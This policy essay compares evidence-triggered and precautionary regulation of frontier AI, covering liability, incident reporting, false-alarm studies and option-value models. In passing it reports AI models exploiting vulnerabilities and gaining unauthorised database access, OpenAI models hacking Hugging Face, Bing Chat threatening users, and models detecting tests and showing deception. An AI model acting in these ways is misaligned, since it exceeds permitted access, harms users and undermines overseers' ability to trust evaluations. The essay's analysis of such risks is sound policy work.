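# Regulating AI on evidence of harm: liability, incident reporting, sector rules and resilience as alternatives to precaution

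## What does it mean to regulate on evidence rather than on precaution?

Under evidence-triggered regulation, rules take effect or tighten only when specified evidence of harm or danger appears. Precautionary regulation restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has shown that harm. In AI policy, the debate between the two approaches is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. People who judge the catastrophic risks of these models to be low or uncertain usually still want some government action. They tend to favour liability for damage, compulsory incident reports, oversight by existing regulators in fields such as medicine and finance, and spending to help society absorb shocks.

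A choice that several companies faced in 2025 shows how the two approaches differ. Before releasing a model, developers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, records that multiple developers could not use such tests to rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This falls far short of showing that the models would provide such help. The companies released the models with extra safeguards.

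Suppose a regulator had made the decision. A precautionary regulator would treat the unresolved test as a reason to delay the model's release, or at least attach conditions to it, until the developer produced better evidence. An evidence-triggered regulator would allow the release and state in advance what could lead it to intervene, such as a controlled study in which novices with the model get further than novices with a search engine, or a foiled plot in which the model gave substantial help. An observation that starts a regulatory response is called a trigger. The comparison with a search engine measures marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds to what existing tools already make possible.

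Waiting for evidence is riskier if the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. If a regulator who waits for evidence learns six months later that the model was dangerous, neither the regulator nor the company can recall it or shut it down.

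In the autumn of 2026, policymakers in Washington argued over a version of this choice. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the block in federal court, according to a Reuters story relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft, which set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could halt a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

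Both drafts allow the government to act before anyone is hurt. They differ in how much the government must know first, and in who has to go to court to change the outcome. If the evidence were as unclear as the 2025 test results, the Senate draft might stop a release, depending on how much power the negotiators agree on, but Anthropic's draft almost certainly would not.

### Weak and strong precaution

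Precaution has no single definition. In *Resilience*, a law review article on governing emerging technologies, Marchant and Stevens (2017) cite a comparison that found major differences among nineteen formulations. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish a weak form from a strong one.

Governments adopted the weak form in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This only removes an excuse for delay. A government still has to point to a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and the measure has to be worth its cost. Applied to the 2025 models, Principle 15 would probably support a duty to add safeguards, but it would not by itself support a ban.

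The strong form of the precautionary principle places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. Its best-known statement came from a meeting of the principle's supporters at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998. On this reading, nobody may authorise a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. A developer that could not rule out that its model would help someone build biological weapons could not release it. This standard is very demanding for a general-purpose model because no set of tests covers everything that users will try.

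Marchant and Stevens complain that most proponents of precaution have resisted saying how strong a sign of risk should trigger it, or how much proof of safety should satisfy it. The complaint is fair, but it applies just as well to those who would regulate on evidence, such as a politician who promises to act "when the evidence is there" but never says what evidence.

Weak precaution and evidence-triggered regulation overlap considerably. A regulator who orders safeguards after a worrying test result is both following Principle 15 and responding to evidence. The remaining disagreement is over who bears the burden when evidence is lacking. Strong precaution places it on the developer, who is not allowed to release the system, whereas evidence-triggered regulation places it on the public, who live with the risk while evidence is gathered.

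### Four approaches, before and after harm

Marchant and Stevens place precaution among four approaches to governing a new technology. Two apply before harm occurs (ex ante) and two apply after it (ex post).

| Approach | Timing | What it does | Their example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Ex ante | Estimates the risk from data, then reduces it to an acceptable level | A new chemical | Gaps in the data; assumptions can shift an estimate by orders of magnitude |
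| Precaution | Ex ante | Restricts the technology until someone shows it to be safe | Genetic modification of a flu virus | Usually ignores what society loses by going without the technology |
| Liability | Ex post | Makes those who cause harm pay for it | A crash of a self-driving car | Causation is hard to prove; the company may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay |
| Resilience | Ex post | Limits the damage and speeds recovery | Artificial intelligence | Comes too late for people already hurt |

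Resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, limit it and recover, fits awkwardly among ex post measures. In Marchant and Stevens's example of a power company facing a storm, resilience means that fewer homes lose electricity and that power returns sooner. Both depend on equipment and plans that the company paid for beforehand. Marchant and Stevens still class resilience as ex post because monitoring programmes, redundant systems and kill switches limit harm only once something has gone wrong.

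The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor adopt the four-part scheme in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and describe resilience as a mixture of ex ante and ex post approaches. That description seems better, and it means that choosing resilience over restriction requires spending money before the harm occurs, based on a forecast.

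Marchant and Stevens put the flu virus under precaution because an escaped virus could do catastrophic damage that nobody could undo. They put AI under resilience because the danger from a superintelligent AI looked to them too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the technology's benefits. This classification depends on their 2017 estimate of the danger. They themselves say that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible.

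Since that estimate, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical not long before. Such break-ins make it harder to call the risk "distant" with confidence, though they are not the irreversible catastrophe that would move AI into the precaution row. The two lawyers also never meant resilience to stand alone. A summary of the article from their own law school, the ASU College of Law, describes resilience as a way to take pressure off risk analysis and precaution, but says it should not replace them entirely.

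### Three ideas under one name

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can mean any of three things, and a person can consistently hold one without the others.

In its narrowest sense, regulating on evidence means acting after harm has occurred. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a market plunge to which high-speed automated trading may have contributed, regulators introduced circuit breakers that automatically halt trading. Members of Congress from both parties reacted similarly in July 2026, when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited a recent event in which OpenAI models had inadvertently hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

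Regulating on evidence of any kind is much broader than regulating only on observed harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. A failed safety test is therefore evidence even when nobody has been hurt, and regulation triggered by test results can be ex ante.

People who call for evidence before regulating AI mean different things by it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects a number of these calls. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, which sounds like a demand for observed harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no departure from existing rules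 until people understood the marginal risks. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only where the policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for light rules based on weaker evidence.

The language of evidence can also be used to make demands of AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls on the country to stop relying entirely on institutional faith when accepting AI's high-stakes outputs, and to ask for verifiable evidence.

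Adaptive regulation consists of rules written to be tightened or relaxed as evidence accumulates, whatever prompted them in the first place. A precautionary ban is adaptive if it lapses after two years unless lawmakers renew it, while a rule adopted after a disaster is evidence-triggered but not adaptive if no one can later relax it. Marchant and Stevens list the usual tools as compulsory periodic reviews, sunset clauses and monitoring of products already on the market. The obstacle is procedure, which limits how far agencies can act on a promise to revise their rules. According to *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018), administrative law in most countries imposes a slow and burdensome process each time an agency changes course, and governments had mostly not taken up proposals to fix this.

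Current American policy is hard to classify as either evidence-based or precautionary. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Yet the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, considers it a de facto licensing system. Whether that is right depends on what happens to a company that declines the test, or fails it and releases the model anyway, and outsiders could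 not see this.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not take a side on what to do about this.

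It does explain why the evidence is slow to arrive. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem it calls the evaluation gap. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, and this evaluation awareness makes test results a weaker guide to how they behave after release. Developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know private, and nobody has systematic data on how common or severe most AI-related harms are.

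Casper and colleagues argue that the supply of evidence depends partly on the rules. After Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause, and no law required it to. If lawmakers wait for more evidence before requiring disclosure, they delay the evidence that disclosure would provide. On this argument, the first rules should be ones that produce information.

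The camps nearly agree on the need for policies that produce better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject licences for powerful models and bans on open weights, also endorse "evidence-seeking policies". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is an attempt at such a policy. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies means to check their claims. Information rules reduce the dilemma but don't remove it, because a regulator facing one of the 2025 models would still have had to allow or block its release before the better evidence existed.

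### Five steps from failure to remedy

Whatever the trigger, responding only after evidence appears takes five steps. Suppose criminals are using a released model to break into hospital networks.

1. Detection: someone notices that something is wrong. A hospital finds the intrusion, or a developer sees odd traffic.
2. Attribution: investigators connect the harm to an AI system, identify which one, and establish that it added something the attackers could not have got elsewhere.
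3. Decision: a body with legal authority concludes that the evidence meets the trigger and chooses a remedy.
4. Action: the regulator or the company carries the remedy out, by withdrawing the model, say, or restricting who can use it.
5. Effect: the remedy changes what happens in the world, and the break-ins fall.

The response lag is the time from when the failure starts to when the remedy takes effect. It includes the period before anyone notices the failure, which official timelines tend to leave out. The steps in the response also depend on one another, so the response fails if any one of them does.

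Marchant and Stevens describe such a break in the case of a person whose lungs are damaged by inhaled carbon nanotubes. The damage may take decades to show, many firms make or use the material, and no study of human populations existed to prove the cause. The harm is therefore detected late and probably never attributed. With an open-weight model, the break comes at the end of the process. Investigators may trace the harm, a regulator may rule within a week and the developer may comply at once, but the copies people have already downloaded keep running.

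The time each step takes varies with the kind of failure, but the choice of trigger determines when the steps begin. If the trigger is an injury, harm accumulates through all five steps. If it is a test result, a regulator may complete them before anyone is hurt, provided that the test was good and the model behaved in it as it would elsewhere. Strong precaution needs no detection or attribution because the restriction is already in place, but it also holds back models that would have done no harm.

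## Why do those who judge AI risk low or uncertain prefer to wait for evidence?

A policy of waiting leaves the public exposed while the evidence comes in, so its supporters need a reason to think that acting earlier would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor give a detailed one in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a "normal" technology in the way that electricity and the internet are normal. Put as premises, their argument runs roughly like this:

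1. Nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe.
2. The state should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
3. Limiting who may build or release powerful AI could make some risks worse.
4. Other measures, such as better defences and better information, would help whether or not the danger is real.

They conclude that governments should gather evidence and strengthen society's resilience, and should mostly leave the release of models alone.

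The fourth premise is the least disputed. The third rests on the worry that if only a few licensed companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model and one flaw will expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that central control might help contain a superintelligent AI, and that spreading the technology widely might make one harder to contain. Whether limits do more harm than good therefore depends on which danger is more likely, and so on the first premise.

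### Probabilities without foundations

The textbook way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 2%. By this method, a government should impose the restriction if it puts that chance at 10%, but not if it puts it at 0.1%.

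Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers use to set prices, or an exact model, as in poker, and neither exists here. Forecasters offer personal judgments instead, and these often differ by orders of magnitude, so some can fall above the 2% line and others below it. There is also no reliable way to measure the benefits people would lose under the restriction.

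Narayanan and Kapoor also call some risks "speculative", meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to hit or miss, and more measurements settled the matter. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold, which more observation would do little to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, speculative in the same sense as the asteroid risk. They consider the risk from biological weapons real rather than speculative, but say it is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

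A speculative risk can still be a large one. The asteroid was also unusually easy to assess, because astronomers could settle the question seven years before any impact. With AI there is no known date, and the first conclusive evidence might be the failure itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect evidence to come sooner, because people will not trust a system with major tasks until it has done minor ones well. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, no one would send it on another errand. This filter works only if systems behave on minor tasks as they would on major ones, and evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt that. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly by examining a model's internals.

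If no probability of catastrophe is well founded, as the first premise holds, then neither is the low one that makes waiting look safe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously promote open model releases, while granting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely to arrive soon. They argue at length that it is unlikely, but that is still a judgment about probability. If such probabilities cannot be trusted, neither side can rely on them, and the case for waiting has to rest on something else.

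### Restrictions that others could reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about liberty. Requiring a licence to develop a model restricts what people may do, whereas funding defences does not, and they hold that only the restriction needs a justification that people with different beliefs could accept. They trace much of the opposition to SB 1047, the failed California safety bill, to the lack of such a justification. Some opponents were protecting their business, but many scholars thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they did not share.

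Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, has long defended a more general version of this view under the name "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society should deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology.

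Narayanan and Kapoor made their own standard more exact in 2026, in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but argued that its dangers emerge in ways even developers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell. In reply they listed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

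- It is precautionary, and more so if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

These marks are matters of degree, and the more of them an intervention shows, the stronger its justification has to be. Voluntary testing before release ranks low. A law that let the government block a model because of what criminals might do with it would show the first two but not the third.

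The second mark proves less than it seems to. To guard against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both would burden suppliers who have done nothing wrong. The law often places such burdens on people who sell things that others might misuse, so these measures should be judged by how heavy the burden is and how much protection it provides. One could also apply their principle to developers, since a person exposed to a model's risks could reasonably reject the developer's opinion that those risks are small.

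Those who prefer to wait draw their historical warnings from the United States. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These examples are selective, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention a counterexample in which the country accepted more federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

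They concede much to Thompson. When worms first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and they find it plausible that government action would have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again. They even accept that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help for a while, but they argue that open-weight models are only months behind, so the time gained is short and governments should use it to improve defences. This last argument does not depend on a low estimate of the danger, so someone who thought the danger grave could accept it, and would then want to know how much a few months were worth.

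### Wanting evidence without thinking the risk is low

Narayanan also joined Bommasani and fifteen others in writing the 2024 article that called for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Dawn Song, another co-author, had earlier co-written a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on managing extreme AI risks. People with such different views of the danger could sign the same text because it left open how large the response should be. They called for lists of risks and possible policies, research on marginal risk, and a blueprint setting out which responses should follow if certain conditions arose.

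A writer for Transformer, a publication on AI policy, welcomed the blueprint but saw a problem with the general demand for evidence, because ideally a catastrophe will never happen and there will never be evidence of one. The evidence has to show something earlier, such as a model's ability to stand in for an expert adviser on weapons.

Casper and colleagues found the article's milestones easy to agree with but too vague to act on. They also reported that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. The article later gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

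### Tobacco, oil and who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues put more weight on history. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies paid for research that cast doubt on the risks and then argued that the evidence was too weak to act on. To show how familiar the argument sounds, they print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart. They come from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer opposing climate action in 1990, and Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposing SB 1047 in 2024.

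The resemblance shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that this one is. By 1965 the evidence on smoking was already strong, and the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that it caused lung cancer in men, whereas Lofgren's letter was about mass casualties that nobody had yet observed. In *Smokescreen*, a popular version of the same argument, Hiscott (2025) points to another difference: some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their own products. Hiscott offers the cynical explanation that they hope to look like the only people able to manage those risks.

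The charge that AI evidence is biased is a stronger objection to waiting, because it holds even if everyone who asks for evidence is sincere. Industry funding is common in the field. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken funding from large technology companies or worked for them. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general capability. A clean safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Lawyers also advise companies not to write dangers down, since an opponent could use the document in court.

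It would be easy to conclude from this that governments should restrict AI at once. Casper and colleagues conclude something narrower. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Limited understanding, they say, can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. For process rules it is a reason to act sooner. They propose fifteen goals, all of the second kind:

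- Governments set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers register frontier systems and document eight things: intended behaviour, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
- Authorities see these documents in full and the public sees them with redactions, while courts may compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors.
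- AI-generated content carries labels, whistleblowers have legal protection, and developers report serious incidents.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues credited the European Union with nine of the fifteen measures in full, and credited the United States with one, the institute.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. They too want transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, reports of adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. In 2026 they complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action even where the two camps agreed. But Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should mainly watch how people use AI, with transparency rules as an exception, whereas many of the fifteen goals apply to the companies that build it.

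### How often is precaution a false alarm?

Critics of precaution say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. The best-known attempt to check this is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that someone had described as needless regulation, and found 88, most of them from a handful of books and articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science had shown, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity did not pose it. Four of the 88 cases met this definition.

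| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Science undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Regulation traded one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four in 88 isn't an error rate for precautionary rules, because the 88 cases are published complaints, not a random sample of those rules. The bias could run in either direction. Critics presumably chose their best examples, which makes it striking that so few held up, but nobody would have written about harmless products that a rule kept from being invented. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) warn against generalising from prominent cases in this way. They compared American and European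 regulation using a representative sample of 100 risks and found no large overall shift towards precaution on either side, although a rival study of selected cases had reported one.

The sorting is open to dispute as well. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. The 32 undecided cases matter even more, because if all of them proved harmless and regulators had acted on each, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but still conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their count can't support that comparison, since the missed warnings in the agency's reports were hand-picked too. It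 does show that many popular stories of over-regulation are weaker than their tellers believe.

False alarms can be expensive. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then they had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came, and the federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and a further $83 million on compensation. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time, and they may be right. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer.

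Economists have measured a less visible harm from precaution in Japan. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the country's nuclear power stations stopped operating and fossil fuels replaced them. Electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather, according to *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021). An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself, but the later abstract omits this comparison. A better comparison would be with the harm from any further accidents the shutdown prevented, since it could not undo the first one, but nobody can observe accidents that didn't happen.

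The Japanese case is also a problem for people who prefer to wait. The shutdown was a response to a disaster, which suggests that a government that waits for evidence of harm can still overreact when the evidence arrives.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

A regulator can restrict something harmless or permit something harmful, and reducing one error usually increases the other. In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette notes that guarding mainly against false alarms seems right in pure science, partly because nobody's welfare is at stake. That reason no longer applies when people may be hurt. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the 2013 report, accordingly criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

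Hansen and Tickner add that false alarms may do less lasting damage, since people can quickly notice over-regulation. One of their four cases, food irradiation, suggests otherwise. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after worrying animal studies and did not allow the irradiation of spices until 1983, although irradiation can kill bacteria in food.

Neither camp puts the whole burden of proof on one side. Narayanan and Kapoor say that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. Neither says how much evidence would be enough. In 2025, some developers could not rule out that their AI models would help novices make biological weapons. Both camps would probably want the test results for those models disclosed. Narayanan and Kapoor would then rely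 mainly on controls over materials and equipment, while Casper and colleagues' argument leaves open whether to hold the models back. The answer depends partly on which mistake a government could still correct later. Economists have tried to settle that question with formal economic models of waiting.

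## When is it worth waiting to learn more before regulating?

The first models of waiting to learn more were about land use. A government considering whether to build on a wilderness can wait and still build later, but once it builds, it cannot get the wilderness back. Nobody yet knows how much people will value that wilderness in twenty years. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of learning more is itself a reason to hold off. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

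Option value is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Because of it, the prospect of better information shifts the best decision today towards options that can be undone later. This shift is called the irreversibility effect, and it holds even for someone who is not cautious and cares only about average outcomes. Waiting can still be the wrong choice, because the loss from delay may exceed the gain.

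Economists have argued over how widely the irreversibility effect holds. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reports that the 1974 papers established it for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits. Later work suggested that it often fails for choices of degree, such as how much to invest. The 2002 paper argues that most of these failures are only apparent, and that the two real ones are "somewhat special". Whether to release an AI model is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the basic result is a reasonable place to start.

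### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to permit an AI system that could be in use for two periods. Use is worth 10 in each period. There is a 10% chance that the system is harmful, and a harmful system still in use in the second period causes harm of 200. Between the two periods, everyone learns whether the system is harmful. The regulator can permit it now, or wait and permit it in the second period if it proves safe.

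If the regulator can always withdraw a harmful system, permitting it now is worth 19 on average, with 10 from the first period and a 90% chance of another 10 from the second. Holding it back is worth only 9, because that gives up the first period's use without avoiding any harm.

If withdrawal never works, permitting the system now has an expected value of zero, while holding back is still worth 9. The regulator expects the same 19 from permission as before, but the 10% chance of being stuck with a system that yields 10 and costs 200 subtracts 19.

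A regulator who ignored the chance to learn would miss the value of waiting. Two periods of use are worth 20 and the average damage is also 20, so permitting the system looks no better or worse than banning it for good. If use were worth 11 a period, the same regulator would permit the system for an expected gain of 2, although waiting would be worth 9.9. In the original example, the option value is 9, which is the difference between the value of waiting with the prospect of learning and without it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

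In practice, withdrawal works with some probability q between 0 and 1. Permitting now is then worth 19q, which beats holding back when q exceeds 9/19, or about 0.47. For a model whose weights are public, q is close to zero.

| Chance that withdrawal works (q) | Permit now | Hold back, if time reveals the truth | Hold back, if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 14.25 | 9 | 0 |
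| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

When time will reveal whether the system is harmful, waiting gives up one period of use, worth 10, but avoids the net loss of 190 that follows if the system is harmful and withdrawal fails. The regulator should therefore permit the system if the chance of harm, multiplied by the chance that withdrawal fails, is below about 5%. If the chance of harm is put at 1%, the regulator should permit the system even if withdrawal never works, but at 50%, withdrawal needs to work about nine times in ten.

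The option-value argument therefore doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe. But it adds a second number that a government can investigate more easily, by rehearsing a withdrawal or studying past recalls.

Restrictions can also be hard to undo, as with food irradiation in the United States, and option value is then a reason to delay regulation. If there is only an even chance that officials would lift the restriction on a system that had proved safe, holding back is worth 4.5 instead of 9, and permitting the system is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.24. A sunset clause, which ends a restriction on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, makes holding back more valuable because the restriction is easier to undo.

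### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each of many sectors uses an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose quality grows faster. The new technology may or may not cause a disaster. If it does, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back, with a probability that corresponds to 1 − q in the example. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when misused.

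In the economists' model, people learn about the risk only as time passes without a disaster. If μ is the current probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which that disaster would arrive, each quiet year lowers μ by about λμ(1 − μ). With the economists' illustrative values, a 20% initial probability and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. The number of sectors using the technology does not affect how fast μ falls.

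A sector should switch to the new technology once a year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration assumes a 50% chance of getting stuck and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Under their formula, if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the first sector switches in about year 18 and the last after roughly 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, the first sectors switch in about year 9, but the last switch only after almost 60 years.

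A better technology should take longer to spread, odd as it seems, for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Second, faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of it.

These long waits depend heavily on where the illustration starts. In year 0 the new technology is no better than the old one, and with the lower growth rate it is only about 6% better after a decade, so waiting gives up very little. If AI already offers large gains, the same model gives a shorter delay. The 20% starting probability is also rough. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts to allow for lesser disasters. They advise readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

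Acemoglu and Lensman argue for regulation because a firm that bears only part of the damage from a new technology switches to it too early. A tax on use could correct this, but a single rate for every sector might lead sectors to switch in the wrong order. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, and so switch early when it ought to switch late. They suggest a regulatory sandbox instead, in which sectors where the possible damage is low may use the technology freely while the rest wait until a set date. In their basic model, some sandbox of this kind always does better than leaving firms alone, though the regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

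### When only use reveals the danger

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) objects to the idea that we learn about harms simply as time passes, which he calls "lab learning". He contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans says laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product.

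This reverses the result of the worked example. A regulator who holds the system back learns nothing before the second period. Allowing use would then bring a benefit of 10 against an average damage of 20, so the regulator would hold the system back again, and the whole policy is worth 0. Permitting the system from the start is still worth 19q, so it is the better choice for any q above zero.

Gans also lets the planner choose how widely people use the technology at first, and assumes that wider use is more likely to reveal harm. When adoption is irreversible, the best choice can be to allow limited use. Suppose that in the example withdrawal never works, and that a trial's chance of exposing a harmful system equals its scale, so that a trial at three-quarters scale has a 75% chance. That trial is worth about 1.1, whereas full permission and holding back are both worth 0. Trials below about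 half scale are worth nothing, because even if they found no harm, too much risk would remain to justify expanding.

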